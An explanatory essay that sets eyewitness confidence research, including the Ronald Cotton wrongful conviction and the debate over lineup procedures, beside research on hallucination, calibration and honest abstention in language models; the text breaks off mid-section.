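# What eyewitness confidence research teaches about honest abstention in language models

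## Lineups, language models and the choice not to answer

Eyewitness confidence research compares how sure witnesses say they are when they identify someone with how often they are right. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1970s, mostly with police lineups. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar problem. A language model can answer almost any question fluently, even when it has no reliable information, so its users need a way to tell which answers are reliable. One remedy is for the model to abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", as witnesses at a lineup can also do.

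### The identification of Ronald Cotton

In July 1984 a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old college student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint. Later that night he raped a second woman nearby. Thompson had tried to study his face whenever there was a little light, and she helped the police make a composite sketch. An anonymous caller said the sketch resembled Ronald Cotton, who worked at a restaurant in the neighborhood. According to Frontline's *What Jennifer Saw* (1997), a documentary that includes interviews with most of the people involved, the police had five other names, and they showed Thompson photos of all six men.

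The witness took nearly five minutes to make her identification. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a long hesitation that ended with the words "I think this is the guy". Gronlund and Benjamin (2018), in *The new science of eyewitness memory*, quote a fuller version, in which she first said "Yeah. This is the one." That first remark sounds more confident. Wixted and Wells class the identification as low-confidence, and the long delay makes that reading more plausible than the words alone would.

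In an interview that PBS published, Thompson recalled that the officers had told her the man might or might not be among the photos. After she chose Cotton, they said, "We thought this might be the one." She then viewed a live lineup of seven men. Cotton was the only one whose photo she had already seen. Cotton's lawyer told Frontline that she wavered between number 4 and number 5, asked both to repeat their steps, and then chose Cotton, who was number 5. An officer told her that she had picked the same man as before, and she remembered feeling "a huge amount of relief". The second victim viewed the same lineup and picked number 4, an innocent stand-in.

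By the trial in January 1985, Thompson was certain. The jury believed her and convicted Cotton without hearing about the second victim's choice. At a second trial in 1987, that woman also named Cotton, and a jury convicted him of both rapes. Another prisoner, Bobby Poole, testified at that trial a few yards from the two women, and both said he was not the man. In 1995 a laboratory tested semen from the case and excluded Cotton. A search of the state's DNA database identified Poole, who confessed. *Ronald Cotton*, a case record by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, dates his release to June 30, 1995, after ten and a half years in prison.

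Thompson had grown more certain while her evidence stayed the same. She also came to remember her earlier choice as more certain than it had been, writing in a newspaper article in 2000 that she had been "completely confident" in the photo identification. Wixted and Wells blame the police for signaling after each choice that she had chosen well. But she had also gone over the events many times for two trials, and rehearsal for cross-examination can raise confidence by itself. Her case alone cannot settle the cause, but experiments can separate the effect of feedback from that of rehearsal. Her case was one of many. Wixted and Wells cite 349 wrongful convictions that DNA testing had overturned in the United States since 1989, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in more than 70% of them.

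### How a lineup works

A lineup tests the police's suspicion that a particular person may have committed a crime. In the usual American form, a witness sees six photos. One shows the suspect, and the other five show fillers, people who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. According to Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, British witnesses watch short videos of nine people one after another.

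Lineups include fillers to expose guessing. A witness who has no memory of the culprit and picks at random from six photos will choose the suspect one time in six. The other five times she will choose a filler, and the police will learn that she was wrong. Thompson's photo lineup lacked this protection because every photo showed a suspect. Wixted and Wells compare such a lineup to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer.

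A witness can do one of four things, and whether she is right depends on whether the culprit is there:

| What the witness does | The culprit is in the lineup | The culprit is not in the lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | Correct identification | False identification of an innocent person |
| Picks a filler | Error, which the police can see | Error, which the police can see |
| Rejects the lineup ("he is not there") | Error: the culprit goes unrecognized | Correct |
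| Says "I don't know" | Abstention | Abstention |

A witness who rejects a lineup is claiming that the culprit is not in it, which can be false, while a witness who says "I don't know" makes no claim about who is in it. In the Cotton case, Poole, the culprit, was in neither lineup, so the correct response both times was to reject the lineup. Thompson falsely identified Cotton, and the second victim picked a filler.

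The police cannot be sure whether a lineup contains the culprit, so psychologists use mock crimes, where they know the answer. Volunteers watch a staged or filmed crime and later view a lineup. A target-present lineup includes the culprit, and a target-absent lineup has an innocent person in his place. Gronlund and Benjamin explain the two basic statistics. The hit rate is the share of witnesses who pick the culprit from a target-present lineup, and the false-alarm rate is the share who pick the innocent suspect from a target-absent one. Some experimenters treat no particular face as the innocent suspect and instead estimate the false-alarm rate by dividing the share of witnesses who pick anyone from the target-absent lineup by the number of faces. If 30 witnesses in 100 pick someone from six innocent faces, the estimated rate is 5 in 100.

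These experiments let researchers vary one circumstance at a time. In 1978, the psychologist Gary Wells sorted the circumstances into two kinds. Estimator variables affect a witness's memory, but the legal system can't control them. They include the light, how long the witness saw the culprit, the delay before the lineup, stress, the presence of a weapon, and whether witness and culprit are of the same race. System variables are those the police can control, such as the number of fillers, the instructions, whether the officer in charge knows who the suspect is, and what the officer says afterward. Thompson faced bad estimator variables, since she saw a man of another race, in the dark, with a knife at her throat. The police could have changed the system variables in her case, including the all-suspect photo lineup and the remark "We thought this might be the one." Wixted and Wells call a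 lineup "pristine" if it gets five system variables right.

The distinction also applies, by analogy, to language models. Someone who asks a model about a fact can't control how rarely it appears in the training text, much as the police couldn't control the street lighting. But people can choose how to word the question and how to score the answer.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

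Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model receives an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article by the company that makes ChatGPT, points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language.

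A language model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. But it can't use patterns to work out a person's birthday. If the birthday appears nowhere in the text, the model can still learn that a date follows "She was born on", and it will supply one. Researchers call this sort of plausible falsehood a "hallucination".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this observation into a theorem. They imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors drawn at random, and the task is to say which are which. Any language model can take the quiz: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise. The share of quiz items that the model gets wrong then sets a floor under the share of errors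 it produces when it writes freely:

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the quiz) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half the quiz. The first correction is tiny for a question about a birthday, since there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, and the authors show that ordinary pretraining pushes it toward zero. So a well-calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must generate false ones.

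For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues tie a pretrained model's error rate to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. That share is a standard estimate, dating back to Alan Turing, of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result covers only pretrained models, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. They note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

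A developer could teach a model to use that reply in the second stage, post-training. People compare or rate the model's answers, or an automatic checker tests them, for instance by running code or matching an answer against a key. Good answers receive a reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like them more probable, so what the model learns about abstention depends on which answers are rewarded. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

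As an example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three dates in three attempts, all wrong. The model could have abstained by answering "I don't know", or hedged by giving an answer with words or a number that express doubt, such as "Possibly March 7, but I am only 10% sure." Unlike an abstention, a hedge still gives the reader a date.

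### Calibration, discriminability, criterion and coverage

Four terms describe how well a witness or model handles its own uncertainty, and an invented example shows how they differ. A model faces 100 questions. It is highly confident on 50 of them and gets 45 right. On the other 50, it has low confidence and gets 15 right. Its developer can let it answer every question or have it abstain when its confidence is low.

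| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Abstain at low confidence | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% |

The criterion is the level of confidence above which the model commits to an answer. The two rows differ only in the criterion, which is higher in the lower row. Raising it reduces coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, from 100% to 50%. The model avoids 35 errors but loses 15 right answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does, so questions about drug doses and quiz questions call for different criteria.

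Discriminability is how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how cautious it is. In the example, the model is highly confident on 45 of its 60 right answers (75%) and 5 of its 40 wrong ones (12.5%). This gap is the same in both rows of the table because the developer has not improved the model's ability to separate the two. If the model were instead highly confident on 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, abstaining at low confidence would halve the number of questions it answered, but the share of right answers would still be 60%.

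Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. The model in the example is calibrated if it states 90% on the first 50 questions and 30% on the rest. If it states 99% and 70%, it is overconfident, but its discriminability is unchanged. A model that states 60% on all 100 questions is calibrated, since 60 of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after post-training.

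The separation between criterion and discriminability comes from signal detection theory, a theory of decisions based on noisy evidence that Gronlund and Benjamin apply to witnesses. Their simplest case is a showup, in which the witness sees a single photo. Guilty suspects match her memory more strongly on average than innocent ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no degree of match proves guilt. The witness says "that's him" if the match exceeds her criterion. If she is determined to see someone punished, she sets it low. A warning that the culprit may not be there raises it, and a warning about the danger of accusing an innocent person raises it further. She can accuse fewer innocent suspects and also miss fewer guilty ones only if the two ranges overlap less, as they do when she has had a longer look at the culprit.

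Real results seldom separate caution from discriminability as neatly as an invented example does. OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Of the answers each model gave, about 24% were right for the older model and 46% for the newer. The newer model clearly had a higher criterion for answering. If o4-mini had skipped half the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right, so the newer model must have either known much more or had some ability to choose where to abstain. Because these are two different models, we can't tell from the figures how much of the gain came from caution and how much from better discriminability or knowledge.

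### What honest abstention requires

A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it would be useless. To abstain honestly, a model has to answer when it knows, decline when it doesn't, and say openly which it is doing. "Knowing" here can mean that the model's answers at the same level of confidence are usually right, which need not imply anything about an inner life.

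Openness matters because a witness or a model can also avoid an answer without admitting uncertainty. An unsure witness who says "he is not there" avoids accusing anyone, but she makes a claim about the police's suspect that she has no grounds for. A model that changes the subject, or buries a guess in general remarks, leaves its reader unable to tell ignorance from evasion. In the 100-question example, an honest model would mark its 50 abstentions as abstentions, so a reader would know to look elsewhere for those answers.

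Researchers disagree about how far stated confidence can support this. Wixted and Wells argue that confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the witness states it at the first test, before anyone has influenced her. Skeptics argue that stated confidence can mislead even in good conditions. The memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus told Science Focus that Wixted overstates how accurate memory is. Kalai and colleagues, who write about language models, focus instead on how tests are scored. They want evaluators to stop scoring "I don't know" as a failure, so that guessing no longer improves a model's score.

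## The view that confidence stated first and without influence can be trusted

In 2012 New Jersey adopted instructions telling jurors that a witness's confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Georgia's supreme court had already advised judges to stop telling jurors that they could weigh a witness's certainty. The psychologists John Wixted, Gary Wells and Laura Mickes think such courts drew the wrong lesson from cases like Ronald Cotton's. In their view, confidence and accuracy are strongly linked unless bad procedures break the link.

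Mickes, Wilson and Wixted (2025), in *The cognitive science of eyewitness memory*, compare memory to other forensic evidence. A careless technician can contaminate a DNA sample, but nobody concludes from this that DNA is unreliable. The remedy is to test a clean sample early. With memory, the test itself can also contaminate the evidence. As Wixted explains in UC San Diego's *How Eyewitness Memory Can Serve Justice*, a witness who sees an innocent suspect in a lineup forms a memory of his face. He will look familiar at any later test because she saw him in that lineup, so only the first test counts.

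On this view, Jennifer Thompson's hesitation over the photos was a fair warning that her identification might be wrong. Wixted and Wells mainly blame the legal system, which ignored that warning.

### The five pristine conditions

The requirements for a "pristine" lineup come from a white paper that Wells and five colleagues wrote for the American Psychology-Law Society in 1998. They treated a lineup as an experiment in which the witness's response tests the police's hypothesis that the suspect is the culprit. Each requirement removes some other reason why a witness might pick the suspect or feel sure about the choice.

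**Each lineup should contain only one suspect.** The other faces, usually at least five, should belong to fillers, people the police know are innocent, so that a witness who guesses will often make an error the police can detect. If the police have several suspects, each one needs a separate lineup.

**A suspect who does not stand out.** Fillers don't protect an innocent suspect if the witness described a man with a mustache and only the suspect has one. Researchers check for this by giving the description to people who never saw the crime. If they can pick out the suspect, the lineup is unfair. A suspect can also stand out in a less obvious way when the police found him through a sketch. Michael McAlister came under suspicion for a sexual assault because he resembled a composite sketch made with the victim's help, and he spent 29 years in prison. The real attacker looked strikingly like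 him. In such cases Wixted and Wells want fillers who also resemble the sketch, so that an innocent suspect is not the only person who looks like the culprit.

Witnesses often assume that their job is to find the culprit, so warning them that he may not be in the lineup makes clear that choosing nobody isn't a failure. In every mistaken identification that DNA testing has overturned, the right answer was to choose nobody. But Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that the warning lost most of its effect if someone had earlier led witnesses to expect the culprit in the lineup. Those witnesses made more mistaken identifications and felt surer of them.

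**An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is** can't steer the witness, even by accident, with a glance or a change of tone. Using such an officer also protects the written record. In a 2014 experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, volunteers ran lineups for other volunteers. Those who didn't know who the suspect was recorded every choice, while those who knew often didn't record it when a witness picked a filler, a person in the lineup who isn't a suspect. This hides evidence that the suspect is innocent, because witnesses pick fillers more often when the culprit is absent. A department with few officers can put the photos in folders and shuffle them, so that the officer can't see which photo the witness is viewing.

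The officer should ask the witness how confident she is immediately after she makes her choice, before anyone comments on it. A court can't recover her original confidence by asking later, because by then she may remember having been surer than she was, as Thompson did.

In 2001, no American jurisdiction had lineups run by an officer who did not know which person was the suspect. By 2017, eight states required this by law, and several others had introduced it by other means.

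### Evidence from mock crimes

Wixted and Wells collected 20 experiments in which adults tried to recognize a face from a lineup designed to be fair, and stated their confidence within five minutes. Fifteen of the experiments used a confidence scale from 0 to 100. For each level of confidence, Wixted and Wells calculated suspect-identification accuracy, the share of identified suspects who were guilty. This accuracy averaged 63.7% when witnesses were 0 to 20% confident and 97.1% when they were 90 to 100% confident.

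The lower figure is less impressive than it looks because half the lineups in most of these experiments contained the culprit, so witnesses who chose at random would have been right about half the time when they picked a suspect. The higher figure is partly due to the measure, which excludes picks of fillers because the police already know those are wrong. Still, accuracy at high confidence was very consistent, ranging from 94.2% to 99.7% across the 15 experiments, while accuracy at low confidence ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%.

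Most of the experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so the reviewers had to estimate the mistaken identifications from all the picks in target-absent lineups. This can make a single study's result look better or worse than it should, depending on which filler happened to look most like the culprit, but these errors should roughly cancel out over many studies. In a later experiment that fits less well, Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) found that confident witnesses were right only about 86% of the time even with fair lineups. Wixted and Wells could not explain the difference and took it as a sign that researchers do not fully understand what determines accuracy at high confidence.

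High confidence can still indicate accuracy when witnesses had a bad view of the culprit. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, examined data from Ayala, Smith and Wells, whose 6,230 participants had seen a culprit at a simulated distance of between 10 and 210 feet. At 10 feet, 33% of the participants identified a suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, and they were right 89% of the time. At the distances in between, accuracy at high confidence stayed close to its level at 10 feet.

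Wixted and Mickes explain this with a likelihood-ratio theory of memory. A witness who realizes that she had a poor view requires a closer match before she says she is certain. In signal detection terms, her discriminability has fallen, and she compensates by raising her criterion for a confident answer. The drop at 210 feet suggests that this compensation is imperfect, though that figure is based on only 33 identifications. Wixted and Mickes leave open whether confidence remains a good guide in extreme conditions.

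### Evidence from police lineups

In real investigations, researchers can't be sure which suspects are guilty, but they know the fillers are innocent and can use this to estimate how many innocent suspects the witnesses picked.

The best-known data come from the Houston Police Department, whose robbery division showed witnesses 348 six-photo lineups between January and December 2013. The suspects were strangers to the witnesses, and the investigators running the lineups did not know who the suspect was. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative". Those who said "positive", the highest rating, picked suspects 72 times and fillers 17 times.

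Wixted and Wells use these counts to estimate accuracy. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect stands out no more than any filler, so witnesses should pick an innocent suspect once for every five times they pick a filler. The 17 confident picks of fillers therefore imply roughly 3 confident picks of innocent suspects (17 ÷ 5). That means about 69 of the 72 suspects picked were guilty, an accuracy of 96%. If anything, this slightly overstates the errors, because some of the 17 filler picks probably came from lineups that contained the culprit, where there was no innocent suspect to pick.

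The calculation depends heavily on the lineups being fair. If an innocent suspect attracted three times as many picks as the average filler, the same 17 filler picks would imply about 10 innocent suspects, and accuracy would fall to 86%. The researchers gave witnesses' descriptions of the culprits to 49 people who had not seen the crimes and asked them to find the suspect in 30 randomly chosen lineups. They picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. This makes an obvious bias unlikely, but the test could not detect, for instance, a witness who recognized an innocent suspect from social media.

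In 2025, Wixted and Mickes tested for a hidden bias in which innocent suspects match witnesses' memories better than fillers do. They used a signal detection model that allowed for this bias, and first confirmed that the model could detect it in simulated data. They found no such bias in the Houston data, which supports the original estimate if the model describes witnesses' decisions correctly.

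The same kind of model estimates the share of suspects who were guilty, and its estimate for Houston was only 35%. To test such estimates, Wixted and Mickes took Ayala's laboratory data and removed the information about which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated the share at 45% for lineups shown all at once (the true share was 50%) and 60% for photos shown one at a time (the true share was 61%). After the researchers adjusted both data sets to equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, accuracy at high confidence was about 97% in both the laboratory and Houston.

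That adjustment matters to a juror, because an identification made with the same confidence is less likely to be correct if the police often put innocent suspects in lineups. If only 35% of suspects were guilty and nothing else changed, average accuracy in the 15 experiments would fall from 97% to about 95% at high confidence, and from 64% to about 49% at low confidence. The police can raise the share of suspects who are guilty by gathering some evidence before they arrange a lineup. In a national survey that Wixted and Wells cite, more than a third of American investigators believed that they didn't need any evidence before arranging one.

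A smaller study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, found a similar pattern to the Houston study. Witnesses picked the suspect in 25 of 26 rapid, absolutely certain identifications of strangers, whereas random picks would have produced about 4. When witnesses were less certain, they picked the suspect about 60% of the time.

### Exonerations and single-suspect showups

If the view is right, witnesses in wrongful convictions should often have been unsure at first. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied 161 DNA exonerations in which a witness had identified the wrong person in court. According to BuzzFeed News' *Study Of Houston Robberies Finds That Eyewitnesses Are Surprisingly Reliable*, the testimony in 92 of them (57%) clearly indicated that the witness had not initially been certain.

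In a larger review published in 2025, Wixted's team examined over 900 exonerations and found a record of the first identification test in 208, Science Focus reports. Only 18 of the witnesses had confidently picked the innocent defendant. The other 190 had rejected the lineup, chosen a filler or identified the defendant only hesitantly. So in about nine cases out of ten, the first test had given the police a reason for doubt. Wixted has counted five exonerations in which a weak or negative first test helped to overturn the conviction.

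We can't use these cases to estimate how often confident witnesses are right, because the review includes only wrongful convictions. The surviving records may also be unrepresentative, as they cover less than a quarter of the cases. Eighteen people went to prison after a witness had been confident from the start, so a witness can be wrong even when their first statement is highly confident.

Many American police departments also use showups, in which the witness views the suspect in person soon after a crime. A showup has no fillers, so it fails the first pristine condition, and in earlier experiments with live showups, confident identifications were right only 75 to 90% of the time. Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, tested whether confidence is still informative in showups. At a science festival in Bristol, 229 visitors watched an actor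 for ten seconds. After a five-minute break, they saw either the same actor or a different one. Fast, highly confident identifications were more likely to be correct, and a confident "no" was evidence of innocence.

The researchers then examined 153 real showups from two American jurisdictions. They couldn't know who was guilty, so they used a scale of the strength of the evidence instead, and again found that confidence indicated accuracy. This extends the case beyond lineups, though the field result depends on how well the scale reflects guilt. An officer can also easily make a showup suggestive. In an earlier field experiment, the suspect stood beside a police officer with his hands held as if in handcuffs, and half of the false identifications were made with high confidence.

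### Why low confidence and high confidence differ

Wixted and Wells treat low confidence differently from high confidence. They regard low confidence at the first test as a warning under any procedure. They argue that if a witness was unsure when she made an identification, her doubt should count for more than a long look at the culprit, in good light and with no weapon in sight, even though those conditions might persuade a jury that her identification was reliable.

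High confidence deserves trust only after a fair test, probably because the known influences that distort confidence mostly raise it. Witnesses become more confident when an innocent suspect stands out in the lineup, when they hear encouraging remarks, and when they rehearse for cross-examination. High confidence can therefore come from a good memory or a bad procedure, and the confidence level alone doesn't show which. Low confidence is harder to blame on a bad procedure, since these influences would normally have raised it.

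However, in a commentary described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund used the same review to show that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions are not pristine. They suggested that a jury might learn more from a witness's confidence than from the quality of the lineup. The two positions are compatible, because confident witnesses can be more accurate than hesitant ones after a flawed procedure and still be wrong too often to convict someone on their word. Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of highly confident identifications at around 80% for highly suggestive showups, compared with about 95% for pristine lineups.

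Confidence also predicts accuracy less well when a witness rejects a lineup than when they identify someone. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, ran four experiments with lineups and showups. In one that used clear and degraded photos, accuracy rose with confidence from 69% to 93% for identifications, but only from 60% to 73% for rejections. A confident rejection is therefore less reliable than a confident identification.

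In a survey by the psychologist Travis Seale-Carlisle, reported in Science Focus, 90% of memory experts agreed that an eyewitness's confidence can be informative if the police follow best practices and ask for it immediately. They also agreed that a confident identification in court is unreliable.

### The internal signal in language models

These psychologists were not writing about language models, but the natural counterpart to their argument would be that a model carries a usable signal of whether its answer is right, even if the confidence in its final wording is misleading.

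Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an early case for this view in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They first looked at the probabilities that models assigned to multiple-choice options. The larger models were well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format. The researchers then had a model write an answer and judge whether it was true, taking the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. This worked better if the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question. Finally, they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predictions carried over partly to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated on them.

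Another method compares repeated answers. If a model gives a different birthday each time someone asks, it is probably guessing. Counting different wordings would be misleading, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped a model's answers by meaning and measured how widely they were spread over the groups. They scored the method's discriminability by how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method averaged 0.79. The probability a model gave to "True", the signal that Kadavath and colleagues had used, scored about 0.70. Both signals are useful but far from perfect. Comparing answers also fails to catch a falsehood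 the model has learned, because the model will repeat it consistently.

Researchers can also look for the signal in a model's internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that made the model decline questions about people by default, unless activity associated with familiar names suppressed it. The model would say which sport Michael Jordan played but declined to answer for "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers switched on the activity for familiar names, the model made up an answer about Batkin. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the internal signal changed whether the model abstained.

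The mechanism can also fail without interference. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model has little information about the person, and the model may then invent an answer. This is loosely like a witness who mistakes an innocent man for the culprit because his face is familiar.

A signal of this kind may not work equally well on every subject. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained programs to detect a model's errors from its internal activity. These detectors did well on the type of question they were trained on but often did poorly on other types. The researchers also found cases in which a model's internal activity indicated the right answer but the model consistently wrote a wrong one.

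## The view that stated confidence misleads even in good conditions

At a New York trial in 2019, John Wixted told the jury that a witness's confidence at the first test matters more than any other factor, "because that's the indicator of whether it's reliable or not". Four researchers thought he had gone too far, including Elizabeth Loftus, known for her work on how misinformation alters memory, and Brandon Garrett, the legal scholar whose exoneration records Wixted had cited to the same jury. In *Convicting with confidence*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) accept that low confidence at the first test is a warning and that confident witnesses are right more often than hesitant ones. But they deny that high confidence makes an identification safe to rely on, because real lineups often fall short of the pristine conditions and nobody in court can be sure when one has met them.

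### What the exoneration records contain

Garrett had trial records for 161 DNA exonerations in which a witness identified the wrong person. Wixted testified that 91 of them had a record of the first test, and that all of those witnesses had made it clear they were not confident. But in Garrett's own breakdown, only 34 witnesses (21%) testified that they had at first been unsure of their identification. In 64 cases, the witness had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15, the witness had said that they never saw the attacker's face. Some cases belong to more than one group, so the numbers add up to more than 91. BuzzFeed News reported that 57% of the witnesses were initially uncertain, but that figure combines all three groups.

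The difference matters because a witness who picks a filler may feel quite sure. The records support Wixted's broader point that the first test often gave the police a reason for doubt, but they are much weaker evidence of how confident the witnesses felt. Most of the information comes from what witnesses remembered at trial, and Jennifer Thompson's case shows how unreliable such memories can be. Lawyers did not always ask witnesses how confident they had been at the lineup, and the police had recorded the entire procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

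In 2018 Wixted and his coauthors wrote that no witness in Garrett's 161 cases had been both mistaken and highly confident. His own larger review in 2025 found some, but they were a small minority. We can't tell from either set of cases how often confident witnesses are wrong, because nobody in the United States counts the arrests and trials that depend on an eyewitness.

### Influences before the first test

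Defenders of confidence want courts to rely on the first test because later ones are contaminated. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that contamination can start before the first test. In their hypothetical example, a customer punches a store clerk. While waiting at the hospital, the clerk sees a newspaper photo of a man arrested for a different assault and decides he is the attacker. The police then put the man in a lineup, and the clerk confidently picks him. The lineup is officially the first identification, but the clerk had already identified the man at the hospital from a single photo, without fillers.

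Such cases may be fairly common. Researchers examined 703 cases involving a mistaken witness in the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of wrongful convictions in the United States. In 321 of them (46%), the innocent person first became a suspect because of a witness's memory. Some witnesses had given a description that fitted that person, and others had seen him before, for instance at a grocery store. In one kind of case, a victim drove past a stranger and told the police he was her attacker.

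When a suspect comes to police attention this way, the lineup is no longer an independent test, because the witness has already picked him out. Choosing him again mostly shows that she remembers her first choice. Kimberley Wade, Robert Nash and Stephen Lindsay raised a similar objection in *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018), arguing that outside influences may often affect witnesses before the police can interview them properly.

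### What an average says about one witness

Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence to diagnose the accuracy*, accept that confident witnesses in pristine experiments are highly accurate on average, but object to using that average to judge a single case. Police and jurors often cannot find out whether a particular lineup was fair, and a high average can hide a group of lineups in which confident witnesses are much less accurate.

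Suppose 90 of 100 highly confident identifications come from fair lineups, where 97% are correct, and ten come from lineups in which an innocent suspect would stand out, where 70% are correct. Overall, 94% are still correct. A juror who hears that figure will trust all 100 witnesses equally, although ten of them deserve much less trust. The fairness check on the Houston police lineups has the same limit, because it averaged over 30 lineups, some of which could still have been unfair.

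Confidence is also a weaker guide to accuracy for some witnesses than for others. Berkowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were bad at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in their mistaken choices, and one study found that confidence was less informative for witnesses aged 40 or older. A court will know a witness's age but probably not how well she recognizes faces.

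The strength of the other evidence also varies from case to case. Wixted and Wells describe a study of 306 California lineups in which the witness identified someone. The police had no earlier evidence against the suspect in 40% of them, and only minimal evidence in another 30%. A confident identification proves less in such cases.

### Why a close resemblance produces confident errors

A witness can judge how well a face matches her memory, but not how many innocent people would match it equally well. If an innocent suspect looks very much like the culprit, she feels the same strong recognition as she would on seeing the culprit. Her confidence then accurately reflects how well the suspect's face matches her memory, but it is a poor guide to whether he is guilty.

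The resemblance can be limited to one feature. In 1986 a woman identified Leonard Callace as her attacker. She had described a man with a full beard and reddish-blonde, afro-style hair. Callace had a full beard, but his hair was straight, and the other five men in the lineup had only moustaches. He spent six years in prison before DNA evidence showed he was not the attacker.

In *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) tested this sort of lineup on 8,925 people. Each participant watched a 30-second video of a crime committed by a man with a distinctive mark on his face, such as a black eye. After eight minutes of questionnaires and puzzles, they saw six photos. In the unfair lineups, the suspect was the only one with the mark, whether he was guilty or innocent. In the fair lineups, the researchers either copied the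 mark onto every face or hid that part of every face.

In the unfair lineups, where the suspect stood out, participants picked the guilty man about twice as often as in the fair ones (57% instead of 29%) and the innocent man about four times as often (36% instead of 9%). Wixted and Wells estimate high-confidence accuracy at about 66% for the unfair lineups and 86% for the fair ones. Colloff and colleagues give slightly lower figures in their own text, 60% and "over 80%". Across all confidence levels, about 63% of the suspects picked from the unfair lineups were guilty, so a highly confident pick was hardly more likely to be right than the average pick.

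The mark was useless as evidence because both the guilty and the innocent suspects had it. In a fair lineup, a witness can see that everyone has the mark and look at other features. In an unfair one, the mark seems to single out the culprit, and she doesn't realize it is misleading her. A witness who knows she saw the crime from far away can allow for that by being slower to claim certainty, but the participants in the unfair lineups made no such allowance. Warning them to be careful might have led them to pick fewer people, but it would not have helped them tell the guilty from the innocent.

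In a 2012 experiment, Mickes, Flowe and Wixted created the innocent suspect by slightly altering a photo of the culprit, changing his hair color, skin tone, and the shape of his nose and face. When the lineup showed all the faces at once, participants picked the culprit from 50% of the lineups that contained him and the innocent suspect from 26% of the lineups that didn't. With equal numbers of both lineups, 66% of the suspects they picked were guilty. Among the most confident participants, the figure was only about 70%.

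Wixted and Wells discuss these experiments and say that their claims apply only to fair lineups. They think an uncanny resemblance is rare when the procedure is otherwise pristine. This may be true if the police found the suspect through fingerprints or a license plate. It is less likely to be true if they found him through a sketch, as happened with Michael McAlister.

### How bad fillers raise confidence

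A lineup can also make a witness too confident if the fillers look nothing like the culprit. *The Dud Effect* (Charman, Wells and Joy, 2011) reports experiments in which adding such fillers, called "duds", made people more confident that another member of the lineup was the culprit.

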